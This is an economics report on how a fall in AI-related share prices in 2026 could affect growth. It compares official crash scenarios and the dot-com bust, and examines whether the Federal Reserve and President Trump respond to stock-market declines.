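Early warnings included few estimates. In December 2025, the OECD said that disappointed investors could set off a fall in share prices, according to Reuters' *Tariffs, AI boom could test global growth's resilience, OECD says* (2025). The IMF had already modeled a "moderate correction" in AI share prices and tighter credit, and estimated that together they would reduce world output by 0.4%. In January 2026, the IMF's *Global economy shakes off tariff shock amid tech driven boom* (2026) added that losses would be larger, especially in the US and Asia, if technology investment also fell sharply. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update* (2026) noted that unneeded equipment becomes obsolete quickly, which would add to the losses.

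The IMF's *Global Prospects and Policies* (April 2026) has the most detailed scenario. First, companies conclude that AI will raise productivity less than they had hoped. US investment then drops 3% below the IMF's main forecast, US shares fall 20%, and shares elsewhere fall 15%. The IMF added these shocks one at a time to a model of the world economy in which central banks adjust interest rates and tax receipts fall automatically.

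The drop in investment alone lowers US GDP by 0.3% in the first year and 0.6% in the second. Private investment is about 18% of GDP, so a 3% cut equals about 0.5% of GDP. The first-year loss is smaller partly because imports also fall. The fall in share prices does more harm, lowering US consumption by 1% of GDP, all in the first year. Together with more expensive credit and other shocks, it leaves US GDP 1.5% below the main forecast.

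| Scenario | Fall in US shares | Other assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMF, October 2025 | "Moderate", in AI shares | Tighter credit | World output −0.4% |
| IMF, April 2026 | 20% | US investment −3%, corporate risk premium +0.75 points | US GDP −1.5%, world −1.2% in the first year |
| OECD, December 2026 | Not reported | Energy prices stay high, risk premiums rise | World growth −0.7 points in 2027 and −0.6 in 2028 |
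| Bloomberg, December 2026 | 20% | Wider credit spreads, more uncertainty, a pause in data center investment | World GDP −1.3% in the first year, US growth near zero |

The OECD figures come from The News International's *OECD flags two major threats to the world’s economy* (2026), and the Bloomberg figures come from 冯. The losses in the OECD's scenario add up to about 1.3% of world output over two years, similar to those in the other recent scenarios, but an unknown part of them comes from energy prices.

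A 1.5% loss would cut US growth in 2027 from the 2.3% that the IMF now predicts to about 0.8%. The IMF treats annual growth below 1% as consistent with a mild recession like that of 2001. Bloomberg's scenario is worse for the US, although it assumes the same fall in share prices. The OECD's main forecast for US growth in 2027 is 2.4%, so growth near zero would mean a loss of more than 2 percentage points. The pause in data center investment probably explains much of the difference.

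The IMF's scenario looks too pessimistic about consumption. For a 20% fall in shares to cut spending by 1% of GDP within a year, households would have to spend about 3 cents less for each dollar lost, almost at once. That amount is at the top of the plausible range, and the speed is about twice what is likely. The IMF also assumes that investors sell government bonds, which raises long-term interest rates and lowers world GDP by 0.3%. Investors usually buy them in a crash, as they seem to have done in early November.

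The IMF's scenario may assume too small a fall in investment, though. Its 3% cut is about $170 billion a year. In Wachter and Wachter's scenario, in which no further leap in AI arrives, five companies reduce their yearly investment by about $650 billion from its 2027 level. If half of that reduction fell in the US, the US cut would be nearly twice what the IMF assumed. Neither the IMF's scenario nor Bloomberg's includes a banking crisis, and Bloomberg's analyst Ana Galvao warned that losses could be larger if banks stopped working normally.

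### The technology crash of 2000 to 2002

Investors have repeatedly overestimated the early profits from new technologies. The Congressional Research Service cites American canals in the 1830s, British railways in the 1840s and the dot-com boom of the late 1990s. The dot-com crash is the most useful comparison, because the economy and its statistics were much like today's.

The Nasdaq Composite fell 78% from its peak in March 2000 to October 2002, and the S&P 500 lost about half its value. The next table gives rounded annual figures, with the Fed's year-end interest rate target.

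| | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real GDP growth | 4% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| Growth in real business investment | 9% | −2% | −7% | 2% |
| Growth in real consumer spending | 5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3% |
| Unemployment rate in December | 3.9% | 5.7% | 6.0% | 5.7% |
| Fed's target rate | 6.5% | 1.75% | 1.25% | 1% |

The recession began in March 2001, a year after the Nasdaq's peak, and lasted only eight months. Business investment took longer to recover, and employment longer still. Employers cut about 2.7 million jobs, or 2% of the total, and did not start adding them back steadily until the second half of 2003.

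Consumer spending grew more slowly but didn't fall, partly because of the policy response. The Fed cut its target rate by 4.75 percentage points in 2001. Congress reduced income taxes that year, and in 2002 it let companies deduct more of the cost of new equipment immediately. Cheaper mortgages also helped raise house prices, so many families gained on their homes while losing on their shares. Besides the crash, the September 11 attacks and the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom weakened the economy by making companies and investors more cautious.

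Today's biggest AI spenders are much stronger financially than most dot-com companies were. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta had large profits before the boom and would keep most of their other business if AI disappointed. Their suppliers, whose profits have risen because of this spending, are more exposed.

Borrowing is a closer parallel to the 1990s, when telecom companies borrowed heavily to lay fiber-optic cable and many went bankrupt because too few customers appeared. Neoclouds and the owners of rented data centers are in a similar position now. The hyperscalers can carry much more debt, but if they stopped renting, some of the damage would fall on the companies they rent from.

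Chips also wear out or become obsolete far sooner than cable, so investment could recover sooner after an AI crash than it did after 2000, even without growth in demand. Suppose an industry owns 30% more equipment than it needs and stops buying. If the equipment loses 25% of its capacity a year, as AI servers do in Wachter and Wachter's model, the surplus disappears in about 11 months. At 5% a year, a plausible rate for cable, it takes about five years. But an AI crash would leave less behind. Internet companies used the surplus cable cheaply for many years, while a surplus AI chip from 2026 will be worth little by 2031.

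Households are more exposed to the stock market than they were in 2000. Policymakers also have less room to help than they did then, because the federal budget has gone from a surplus to a large deficit and inflation is well above the Fed's goal.

### The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026

On November 5, 2026, two days after the midterm elections, the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5% to 24,315, about 12% below its October record. The S&P 500 fell 4.4%. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) linked the losses to voters' support for limits on data centers. *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (Reuters, 2026) reported that investors, already worried about financing and the returns on AI spending, feared that the Democrats' victory would slow construction.

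Companies closest to the construction boom lost the most. During the day Nvidia fell 9%, CoreWeave 12% and the chip designer AMD 15%. The yearly cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default for five years reached a record. UBS analysts estimated that pauses in construction could put at risk around 30% of the US data center capacity expected in 2028. That would affect GDP mostly in 2027 and 2028.

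Reuters reported that the companies in the Nasdaq 100, an index of large nonfinancial companies listed on Nasdaq, were on course to lose more than $2 trillion of market value that day. Even if American households had owned all the shares, cutting their yearly spending by 1 to 3 cents for each dollar lost would mean a reduction of $20 billion to $60 billion for a $2 trillion loss, or at most 0.2% of GDP.

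The selling continued on November 25, when the Nasdaq 100 fell more than 4%, according to The Irish Times' *US stocks sell-off deepens as AI trade cracks* (2026). The financial news site 24/7 Wall St. reported that the PHLX index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November. On December 4 the Nasdaq Composite fell another 2.4% to 24,187 after reports that Nvidia would probably delay a quarterly filing and that OpenAI was behind its own fourth-quarter revenue targets, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026). The same article reported that Oracle, which depends on OpenAI's payments, fell to its lowest price in more than three years.

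The Nasdaq Composite closed only 0.5% lower on December 4 than on November 5, so it must have recovered between the worst days. The December 4 close was about 12% to 13% below the index's record, a much smaller fall than in 2000–2002 and smaller than the 20% fall in the IMF and Bloomberg scenarios. If households' shares have lost about 10%, or $5.5 trillion, households will eventually cut their yearly spending by $55 billion to $165 billion. If that cut is spread over two years, it would reduce GDP growth by 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points a year. Households would still have much of the $10.7 trillion they gained on shares in the second quarter.

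Economic data since the sell-off show no clear sign of damage. The Straits Times reported that the economy lost jobs in November, which economists had not expected, but that unemployment fell to 4.0% and consumer sentiment improved in early December. The sell-off probably didn't cause the job losses, because the monthly count covers pay periods that include November 12, only a week after the steepest fall, and few employers cut staff that fast. Investors still expected the Fed to raise interest rates the following week, though they now expected fewer increases in 2027.

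GDP figures are even less informative so far, because the third-quarter figures cover the months before the fall and the early fourth-quarter estimates that Chinn reported rest mostly on data from October and earlier. BEA normally publishes its first official fourth-quarter estimate in late January, around the time the hyperscalers report their spending and update their plans for the year.

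## How the Federal Reserve responds to the stock market

Many investors believe the Federal Reserve will cut interest rates if share prices fall far enough. They call this the "Fed put", after the put option, a contract that lets its owner sell a share at a fixed price however low the market goes. *What a wobbling stock market means for Fed rate hikes* (Irwin, 2026) lists four years since 2000 in which turbulent markets led the Fed to turn toward lower rates: 2001, 2007, 2016 and 2019. Yet in early December 2026, a month after the steepest one-day fall in AI shares, investors expected the Fed to raise rates.

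### Information, spending or rescue

The Fed might cut interest rates after share prices fall because the fall is a sign of economic trouble. Investors often hear about canceled orders before government statisticians do. The Fed might also cut rates because the fall itself does harm, by making shareholders poorer and less willing to spend. Both reasons fit the Fed's legal goals, unlike protecting investors from losses.

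Any of the three motives can lead officials to make the same rate cut, and they can have more than one motive at once. But the motives imply different behavior in other situations.

| If the Fed… | …it should |
|---|---|
| uses share prices as information | respond less when only investors' mood has changed, or when better data point the other way |
| responds to the effect on spending | respond to any lasting fall, whatever the cause, and also to rises |
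| protects investors | cut by more than its own forecasts justify, even when inflation is high |

### The pattern since 1994

*The Economics of the Fed Put* (Cieslak and Vissing-Jorgensen, 2020) provides the most detailed evidence. It measures how much US shares gained or lost, compared with Treasury bills, between one scheduled Fed meeting and the next. It excludes the day of each meeting and the day before, when share prices may be reacting to the Fed.

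From 1994 to 2008, a 10% fall in share prices between Fed meetings predicted an interest rate cut of 32 basis points (0.32 percentage points) at the next meeting and a total of 127 basis points after one year. The Fed usually changes rates in steps of 25 basis points, so this is a little more than one step at first and about five within a year. From late 1982 through 1993, falls in share prices did not predict cuts.

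The one-year figure overstates the effect of the fall in share prices, because shares often drop at the start of a recession and the Fed then also responds to months of bad news about jobs and output.

Cieslak and Vissing-Jorgensen next looked at the forecasts that Fed staff prepare before each meeting. After 1994, share returns explained 33% of the variation in revisions to the next quarter's growth forecast, up from 4% before. Share returns explained these revisions better than any of 38 economic indicators. When shares fell 10%, the staff lowered their forecast of growth over four quarters by just under one percentage point and raised their forecast of unemployment by about half a point.

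These forecasts make it possible to look for signs of a rescue. The researchers used a version of the Taylor rule, a formula that relates interest rates to inflation and the state of the economy. Simplified, it is

$$\Delta i = a + b\,\pi^{e} + c\,g^{e} + d\,s^{-}$$

where Δ*i* is the change in the Fed's target rate, π*ᵉ* and *gᵉ* are the staff's forecasts of inflation and growth, and *s*⁻ is the share return when it is negative and zero otherwise. If the Fed cuts by more than its forecasts call for when shares fall, *d* should be well above zero. Without the forecasts in the equation, the estimate of *d* was 5.35. With them, it dropped to 1.66 and was no longer statistically different from zero.

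The Fed's view of the economy therefore accounts for about 70% of the link between share falls and rate cuts. This is evidence against the rescue theory, although an estimate of 1.66 is consistent with a modest extra response.

The paper finds little evidence that officials relied on overly gloomy forecasts to help investors. Since 1994, Fed forecasts have not reacted more to share prices than private forecasts have, or more than the economy's later performance justified. This comparison tests only the forecasts, so the Fed could still have cut rates too much in response to sound ones.

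### What officials said about shares

To find out why officials watch the market, Cieslak and Vissing-Jorgensen searched the minutes of 184 Fed meetings from 1994 to 2016 for phrases such as "stock market" and "equity prices". They found 975 mentions, about a third of the number for employment and unemployment, and sorted them by meaning.

| How the minutes treat the stock market | Share of mentions |
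|---|---|
| As something that affects the economy | 38% |
| As a predictor of the economy | 8% |
| As a market whose movements need explaining | 11% |
| Description only | 38% |

The wealth effect alone accounted for 22% of all mentions, far more than any effect on business investment. Transcripts of the meetings show a similar balance. Alan Greenspan, Ben Bernanke and Janet Yellen, who chaired the Fed in turn, treated the market as a cause of economic changes in 43% of their remarks about it and as a predictor in 15%.

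The staff forecasts suggest that share prices matter more as a predictor of the economy than these counts imply. Even with today's large shareholdings, a 10% fall in share prices would reduce spending by at most about 0.5% of GDP. The staff lowered their growth forecasts by nearly twice as much after a fall of that size, in years when shares were worth less relative to the economy. They must have taken the fall as a sign of other problems, or have been reacting to the same bad news as investors.

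The Fed's meeting records can't rule out that officials wanted to protect investors. Officials know that the public will read the minutes within weeks and the transcripts after about five years, so they have good reason to describe a rate cut as support for consumer spending.

### Separating cause from effect

Share prices and interest rates affect each other, which makes the Fed's response hard to measure. In simplified form,

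$$i = \beta s + \varepsilon \qquad\qquad s = \alpha i + \eta$$

Here *i* is the change in short-term interest rates, *s* is the share return, β is the Fed's response to shares, and α is the effect of rates on shares. The shocks are ε, a change in policy unrelated to shares, and η, news that moves shares first. Since higher rates usually lower share prices, α is negative. A simple comparison of *i* and *s* does not separate α from β.

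Roberto Rigobon and Brian Sack got around this in 2003 by comparing calm periods with turbulent ones. If share prices become more volatile for reasons of their own, while policy shocks stay the same size, any change in how rates and shares move together must come from the Fed's response:

$$\beta = \frac{\text{change in the covariance of } i \text{ and } s}{\text{change in the variance of } s}$$

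Suppose the variance of share returns rises from 1 to 5 in a turbulent period and the covariance rises from −0.012 to 0.100. Then β is 0.112 ÷ 4, or 0.028, so a 5% fall in shares lowers interest rates by 0.14 percentage points. Using the calm period alone would give a negative β, wrongly implying that the Fed raises rates when shares fall.

Rigobon and Sack's estimate for 1985 to 1999 was also a 14-basis-point cut for a 5% fall in share prices. Cieslak and Vissing-Jorgensen note that this result depends heavily on the crash of October 1987. When they applied the same method to 1994 to 2008, they found a cut of only 2 basis points. They think the method misses much of the response because it relies on investors understanding at once how the Fed will react, and in those years the Fed often cut more than investors expected. That is plausible, but the small estimate could also mean that much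 of the 32-basis-point pattern comes from bad news that affected both share prices and policy.

To test causation themselves, the researchers separated falls in share prices that happen because investors expect lower profits from those that happen because investors demand a higher return for taking risks. They did this by looking at how shares and bond yields moved together, and found that both kinds of fall predicted rate cuts. A fall that comes from fear alone reflects less news about companies, so the Fed's response to it suggests that share prices themselves matter. The evidence isn't conclusive, because fearful investors also lend less, which can slow the economy even if nobody's spending depends on shares.

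### Why falls have mattered more than rises

In the 1994–2008 data, share gains between meetings mostly did not predict rate increases. Similarly, discussion of falling share prices in the minutes predicted rate cuts, but discussion of rising prices did not predict rate changes. Two other studies that Cieslak and Vissing-Jorgensen cite, by Hoffmann and Ravn, also found an asymmetric response.

Inflation may explain this asymmetry, which looks like favoritism toward shareholders. Inflation was low and stable for most of those years, so a rising market gave the Fed little reason to raise rates. If so, the put should disappear when inflation is high.

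The Fed kept raising rates as shares fell in 2022 because inflation was the highest in about 40 years. The S&P 500 fell 25% between January and October, while the Fed raised its target rate from near zero to more than 3%. If officials had put investors first, they would have stopped much sooner. In late 2018, inflation was close to 2%, which gave the Fed more room to change course. It raised rates that December during a steep fall in shares, but paused a few weeks later and cut three times in 2019. Irwin makes the same point about the 2010s as a whole, when inflation below the Fed's goal left officials free to drop planned increases.

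### Investors who expect a rescue

Belief in a Fed put can lead investors to take more risk before any crash. Suppose shares have an even chance of rising 30% or falling 40%. The average return is −5%, so a fund doesn't buy them. If its managers think the Fed will limit the fall to 20%, the average return becomes +5% and they buy, perhaps with borrowed money. Economists call it moral hazard when people take more risk because they expect someone else to bear part of the loss.

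The danger is greatest when the belief is wrong. If inflation prevents the Fed from cutting interest rates, the fund faces the full 40% loss on shares it would otherwise have avoided.

Newspapers have written about the put since at least 2000, but there is limited evidence that it has encouraged borrowing. Cieslak and Vissing-Jorgensen conclude that before the 2008 financial crisis, the firms that took on more debt when investors demanded less reward for risk were mostly securities dealers. Fed officials discussed moral hazard, especially after the crisis, but it doesn't seem to have affected their decisions much. This evidence doesn't cover today's data center lenders, many of which are private funds that were much smaller then.

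### Whether to act against a boom

If the Fed cuts rates after crashes, it could also raise them during booms to make crashes smaller. Economists call this "leaning against the wind" and have argued about it for decades.

The best-known case against responding to share prices themselves is from Ben Bernanke and Mark Gertler, who argued in 1999 that a central bank should respond to them only as far as they affect expected inflation. Central bankers are no better than investors at telling a bubble from a justified rise. Interest rates also affect the whole economy, so a rate high enough to deter speculators will hurt everyone else first. In 1928 and 1929, for example, the Fed raised rates partly to curb speculation in shares, but share prices kept climbing until the crash of October 1929, by which time the economy was already shrinking. Sweden's central bank raised rates in 2010 and 2011, partly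 out of concern about household debt, then had to cut them when inflation fell well below its target.

Supporters reply that cleaning up after a crash can cost far more than preventing one, as the 2008 crisis did. Investors also become more confident of a rescue if the Fed cuts rates in every bust but never raises them in a boom. Jeremy Stein, then a Fed governor, argued in 2013 that a higher interest rate reaches every borrower, whereas regulators who stop a bank from lending too freely may just push the borrowing to firms they don't supervise.

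Stein's argument applies better to the debt behind data centers than to the share prices of the largest technology companies. Higher rates deter home buyers far more than they deter those companies, so an increase large enough to stop Microsoft from building data centers would severely damage the housing market. A smaller increase might still discourage the neoclouds, which depend on borrowed money.

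High inflation has made the disagreement less important for now, because Bernanke and Gertler also advise raising rates when a boom pushes inflation above target.

### Rate decisions in 2025 and 2026

The Fed's record since the start of 2025 does not look much like a put. The S&P 500 fell about 6% between the January and March meetings of 2025. Based on the 1994–2008 pattern, we would expect a cut of about 0.2 percentage points after a fall of that size, but the Fed left rates unchanged. Shares then fell about 12% in early April, after President Trump announced new tariffs. We can infer little from the Fed's decision to hold rates again in May, because shares had recovered nearly all of that loss by the meeting.

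The Fed later cut interest rates three times, by a quarter of a point each, in September, October and December 2025. The S&P 500 was at or near record highs each time, so a falling market can't explain the cuts. The job market was weak enough to explain them, with job creation close to zero over the year, according to Fed Governor Michael Barr (Barr, 2026, *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*).

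By the summer of 2026, inflation was the main problem. Kevin Warsh, who became chair in May, spoke in August at the Fed's annual gathering in Jackson Hole, Wyoming. According to the text of his speech, *In Our Time* (Warsh, 2026), consumer prices on the PCE index had risen 3.7% over twelve months and at a 4.1% annual rate over the latest six. Most of the rate-setting committee had nevertheless chosen to wait in July. The committee raised rates in September, while AI shares were still rising toward their October record.

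The Fed held rates on October 28, although Governor Lisa Cook and Beth Hammack, president of the Cleveland Fed, pushed for a further quarter-point rise (Central Banking, *Fed holds rates as Warsh cuts number of meetings*, 2026). Warsh also announced that some future meetings would cover strategy and not set rates. That will leave the Fed with fewer scheduled chances to respond to a crash, though it can act between meetings, as it did in January 2001.

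AI shares fell sharply the next week, but officials kept moving toward higher rates. New data showed that inflation had picked up in October, eventually reaching 3.8% on the PCE index, and many committee members signaled support for more increases, as Rugaber (2026) reported in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact*. On November 20, EconoTimes (2026) reported in *Fed Debate Widens as Warsh Rejects Routine Forward Guidance* that the October minutes showed broad support for tightening. Governor Christopher Waller backed a possible quarter-point rise in December and did not rule out a larger one.

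| Date | Decision | Share prices |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | No change | Down about 6% since the January meeting |
| September, October and December 2025 | Three quarter-point cuts | At or near record highs |
| July 2026 | No change | AI shares down since early June |
| September 2026 | Increase | Rising toward the October record |
| October 28, 2026 | No change | Near the record |
| December 2026 | Not yet decided on December 5 | Nasdaq about 12% below its record |

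The committee meets in the week after December 5. Irwin called a rate increase "likely". He thought the Fed might have been able to wait for clearer evidence if it had not cut rates three times in 2025 and then put off raising them over the summer. He quotes Tim Duy, an economist at the forecasting firm SGH Macro Advisors, who thought the market fall would have to become "considerably more severe" to prevent further increases in January and March.

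A standard version of the Taylor rule shows why a fall of this size is unlikely to change the decision:

$$i = r^{*} + \pi + 0.5\,(\pi - 2) + 0.5\,y$$

In this formula, *r\** is the neutral rate (the inflation-adjusted interest rate that neither speeds up nor slows down the economy), π is inflation and *y* is the percentage by which GDP exceeds its sustainable level. If households' shares lose 10% of their value, GDP will eventually be about 0.2% to 0.5% lower, which lowers the formula's rate by 0.1 to 0.25 percentage points. The rate is 2.7 points higher with inflation at 3.8% than at 2%.

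Warsh doesn't trust the Taylor rule to set rates, and the Fed never follows it exactly. But a fall in shares would have to be several times larger, or set off a credit crisis, to outweigh that much inflation. The job losses reported for November are a better reason to delay than the stock market.

A rate rise in December would be evidence against the idea that the Fed always protects investors. It would not distinguish between the other two explanations, because officials could have noticed both the warning from the market and the loss of spending and still considered inflation more urgent.

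### Warsh on share prices

Warsh criticized the Fed's attention to the stock market long before he led the central bank. In a 2016 television interview that Cieslak and Vissing-Jorgensen quote, he called Fed officials more "asset price dependent" than data dependent, and complained that they became afraid to act whenever shares fell. A rate rise after the autumn's losses would fit that view.

Warsh does want the Fed to use share prices as information. In his Jackson Hole speech, he listed asset prices across sectors among the signals that should inform its outlook, along with the cost of credit, the dollar and commodity prices. He also said that the Fed needed to gauge how company spending and profits were affecting asset prices, incomes and consumption, which comes close to describing the wealth effect. He objects to a market in which traders look mainly to the Fed for guidance while the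 Fed looks to them. He argued that if officials then misjudge the economy, people who own no financial assets are hurt most.

Warsh said he would be "hard pressed" to call financial conditions restrictive at a time when credit was cheap and share prices were calm. In this case, rising markets counted in favor of higher rates, a pattern Cieslak and Vissing-Jorgensen did not find in the earlier low-inflation years.

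### Will AI lower inflation?

Before he became chair, Warsh argued that AI would let the Fed cut rates. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent supported the idea, according to Market Realist's *Trump's Fed chair pick says AI can help reduce interest rates* (2026), though many economists did not.

The argument depends on labor costs. The cost of the labor in each product changes by roughly

$$\text{wage growth} - \text{productivity growth}$$

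where productivity is output per hour of work. If wages rise 4% a year and productivity 2%, labor costs per product rise 2%. If AI raises productivity growth to 3%, they rise only 1%, and companies can afford smaller price increases. The economy can then grow faster without overheating.

The strongest objection is that a data center adds to demand for chips, copper, electricity and electricians before it makes anyone more productive. Barr warned early in 2026 that the boom could raise inflation in the near term, according to InvestmentNews' *For Kevin Warsh, all-powerful AI equals 'American Ingenuity'*. Inquisitr reported in *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh maps 3 AI scenarios, including job losses* (2026) that by November many of Warsh's colleagues blamed the buildout for faster price increases, and that smartphone prices had just risen at the fastest pace on record.

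Another objection is that faster productivity growth probably raises the neutral rate. People who expect higher incomes save less, and companies with better prospects borrow more, so a higher interest rate is needed to keep demand in line with supply. Continuum Economics' *AI, Fed and Inflation and Disinflation Risks* (2026) listed this among the points on which Warsh and Fed officials disagreed before he took over.

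The effect on inflation is also shorter-lived than the effect on the neutral rate. Productivity gains can hold inflation down for a few years, but the Fed will eventually adjust rates to bring inflation back to 2%. The neutral rate stays higher for as long as growth stays high. A successful AI boom could therefore allow somewhat lower rates at first and require higher ones later.

It may take years to learn which stage the economy has reached. John Williams of the New York Fed said in May that such changes are extremely hard to identify as they happen, because expectations adjust slowly. At first the economy will probably behave as if the productivity gain were temporary (Reuters, *Fed's Williams*, 2026). That slightly strengthens Warsh's case, since people who don't yet expect higher incomes won't spend them in advance, but shareholders can already spend some of their gains from AI's expected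 profits.

Warsh has become more cautious. He said in San Francisco on November 16 that productivity growth had been fairly strong but had not "broken out definitively and structurally to the upside." At Jackson Hole, he had put more weight on rising prices than on AI's potential to restrain them.

### The three scenarios of November 16

In a speech opening a conference of the Fed's task force on productivity and jobs, Warsh described three ways the AI boom could turn out. He called them "illustrative scenarios, not forecasts", according to Inquisitr, which quotes the speech at length. Following an order from President Trump, he referred to AI as "super intelligence". Warsh did not say what he would do with rates, so the last column of the table is an inference from the arguments above.

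| Scenario | What Warsh described | Likely effect on interest rates |
|---|---|---|
| AI benefits most workers and owners | Growth stays above its long-run average, with close to full employment | Perhaps lower at first, then higher as the neutral rate rises |
| AI displaces workers | Growth is above average, but unemployment rises beyond what is consistent with full employment | Unclear, because lower rates create demand but don't retrain people |
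| AI disappoints | Expected returns and share prices fall, the economy slows and unemployment rises | Lower, unless inflation is still high |

In the third scenario, the economy eventually recovers, but without the productivity gains. Share prices matter most to the Fed in this scenario. Warsh presented the fall in share prices as a cause of the slowdown, as Fed officials have usually done in their minutes. He didn't say whether the Fed would cut rates in response.

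A crash would be hardest for the Fed to handle if inflation were still near 4%. The end of the AI buildout would ease the shortages of chips and construction workers, so inflation might fall within a year or so. But the Fed would have to decide whether to cut interest rates before it knew if that would happen. Cutting at once could prolong the inflation and confirm investors' belief that the Fed will step in to support share prices, while waiting could deepen the recession.

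Rugaber noted that Warsh did not mention inflation in the speech but spent more time on AI's dangers than in earlier speeches. Fed staff have begun to study the scenarios with economic models.

The task force's three leaders all have ties to companies that gain from AI. They are Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist; Charles Jones, a Stanford economist on leave at Anthropic; and Asha Sharma, a Microsoft executive (Federal Reserve, *Productivity and Jobs*, 2026). Warsh said at Jackson Hole that their recommendations would not affect current rate decisions.

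### How far AI shares have moved rates

AI shares have probably pushed US interest rates up slightly by leading their owners to spend more. If shareholders spent 1 to 3 cents of each dollar they gained from the largest technology companies' shares in 2025, that spending raised GDP by roughly 0.1% to 0.4%. Under the Taylor rule above, that increase implies an interest rate up to 0.2 percentage points higher, which is less than a single quarter-point step.

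Demand for data centers has probably raised interest rates more than the share gains have. In the same formula, each extra 0.1 percentage points of inflation raises the recommended rate by 0.15 points. The buildout has had the larger effect if it accounts for more than about 0.13 percentage points of the 3.8% inflation. It probably does, because memory chips, computers and smartphones have all become much more expensive, although the Iran war and other causes have contributed to inflation too.

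The autumn fall in share prices has had no visible effect on the Fed's decisions so far, but investors came to expect fewer interest rate increases in 2027. This could be because they believe in a Fed put, or because they expect less AI spending to mean less inflation.

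## How the president and Congress respond to the stock market

The Fed's minutes and staff forecasts help researchers judge whether officials cut rates because of share prices or because of the economy. The White House publishes nothing comparable, so the evidence about President Trump comes from the timing of his decisions and from what he and his advisers say. Many investors believe in a "Trump put", the idea that he will drop a policy if the market falls far enough. Most of the episodes behind that belief involve tariffs and falls in the whole market. They matter for AI because AI companies, broadly defined, make up around half of the S&P 500, so a steep fall in their shares would also pull down the index.

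### Telling influence from coincidence

A policy reversal soon after a market fall doesn't prove that the fall caused it. Bond yields, polls, gasoline prices or a concession from the other side may explain the decision equally well. Officials' explanations help to identify the cause, although officials who have backed down have a reason to deny it. The evidence should also include cases where shares fell and the policy stayed, which lists of reversals leave out.

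Trump drops many threats anyway. In Bloomberg's *Trump carries out one in four tariff threats* (2026), two economists review 49 tariff threats and new trade investigations between November 2024 and January 2026. Trump had followed through on about a quarter of them, and had withdrawn or not yet imposed 43%. Suppose a president who watches the market would drop 80% of the threats that cause a steep fall, and one who ignores it would drop 43%. Each reversal then multiplies the odds that he watches the market by

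$$\frac{0.80}{0.43} \approx 1.9$$

and each refusal multiplies them by 0.20 ÷ 0.57, or about 0.35. One refusal nearly cancels out two reversals. The 80% is invented, and the 43% is too high for outright withdrawals because some of those threats were still pending, so a real reversal may be somewhat stronger evidence than this.

The threats Trump dropped also tended to be the ones that would have raised tariffs the most. Such threats frighten investors, but carrying them out would also do the most economic damage, so a president who cared only about growth would have reason to drop the same ones.

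### Share prices as a scoreboard

In July 2026 Trump became the first president to ring the stock market's opening bell from the Oval Office. *Trump makes the stock market his scoreboard*, a Reuters analysis (Bogage, 2026), describes how he treats record share prices as proof that his policies, including his tariffs and the war with Iran, work. He has cited the market at rallies, in meetings with foreign leaders and at a Medal of Honor ceremony. Stephen Moore, an economist who sometimes advises him, conceded to Reuters that share prices are "not a perfect correlation" with the health of business but called them an important indication.

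The White House replies that Trump wants more people to own shares. A spokesman told Bogage that Trump was focused on "ensuring every American has a stake" in the country's success. The 2025 tax law created "Trump accounts", investment accounts for newborns into which the government deposits $1,000, and in February 2026 Trump announced plans to match up to $1,000 of workers' retirement contributions. The accounts will take a long time to make much difference, since the deposit would grow to about $3,400 by a child's 18th birthday at 7% a year. They could also strengthen the political case for protecting share prices, because more voters would lose money in a crash.

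Trump told CNBC (2026) on July 2 that the market had set records on 81 days of his term, and joked that if it fell he would talk about something else. The market's gains under him are good but not unique. *How Trump 2.0's stock market stacks up with predecessors* (Primack, 2026) reports that the S&P 500 rose 27.5% in the first 20 months of Trump's second term, compared with 28.5% in the same part of his first and 32.4% under Barack Obama.

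After the midterm elections of November 3, 2026, President Trump kept talking about the stock market even when it fell. The Irish Times' *Donald Trump takes credit for a stock market rally* (2026) noted that he had warned a Democratic victory would cause a depression like that of 1929, but took credit when shares rose the day after his party's defeat. Raw Story's *Trump’s ‘Record High’ stock market brag goes up in smoke* (2026) quoted his post from that day, "Stock Market just hit another Record High." Analysts attributed the rally partly to relief that he had accepted the result.

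AI shares fell sharply the next day, and Trump blamed the election, according to Raw Story's *Trump rages over election night market plunge* (2026). On November 22, Trump (2026) wrote that the market had lost more than $6 trillion since the vote, that the Nasdaq was down 20%, and that this was "100% due" to the Democrats.

Investors did fear that Democrats would slow data center construction, but the Nasdaq had already fallen about 7% from its October record by the close on November 4, the day Trump celebrated a record high. The 20% figure also looks too large if he was counting from the election, because the index would then have had to rise about 18% in the next two weeks to reach its December 4 close, despite steep falls on two of those days.

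These statements show that Trump uses the market to praise himself and attack opponents, but not that the market changes his decisions. Still, a president who has told voters to judge him by share prices has more to lose when prices fall.

### The tariff pause of April 2025

The best-documented case began on April 2, 2025, when Trump announced steep tariffs on most countries. On April 9, hours after the highest rates took effect, he suspended most of the increases for 90 days. By then the S&P 500 had fallen 11%, according to Axios' *The "Trump put" wasn't dead, it was just resting* (2025), and the yield on ten-year Treasury bonds had risen half a percentage point in two days.

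The timing suggests that bonds influenced Trump more than shares did. The S&P 500 had lost most of that 11% by Friday, April 4, yet he did not change course through the following Tuesday. The new development that week was the jump in Treasury yields, which raises the cost of mortgages and government borrowing. Investors usually buy Treasury bonds when shares crash, so heavy selling of both was a sign that the financial system itself might be in trouble.

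Officials gave conflicting explanations:

| Who | Explanation for the pause |
|---|---|
| Trump, on April 9 | People were getting "yippy" and afraid, and "a little queasy" about bonds |
| Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, on April 9 | It had been the plan all along, and bonds had not forced it |
| Kevin Hassett, Trump's economic adviser, on April 10 | The Treasury market made the decision a bit more urgent |
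| Trump, on April 22 | "It wasn't for that reason" |

McKenna's *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent denies bond market panic pushed Trump* (2025) reports Bessent's denial, and Axios' *Why the mighty bond market spooked Trump* (2025) reports Hassett's remark. Trump made his later denial in an interview with TIME. Trump's first explanation is probably the most reliable, because he gave it within hours and it was less flattering to him.

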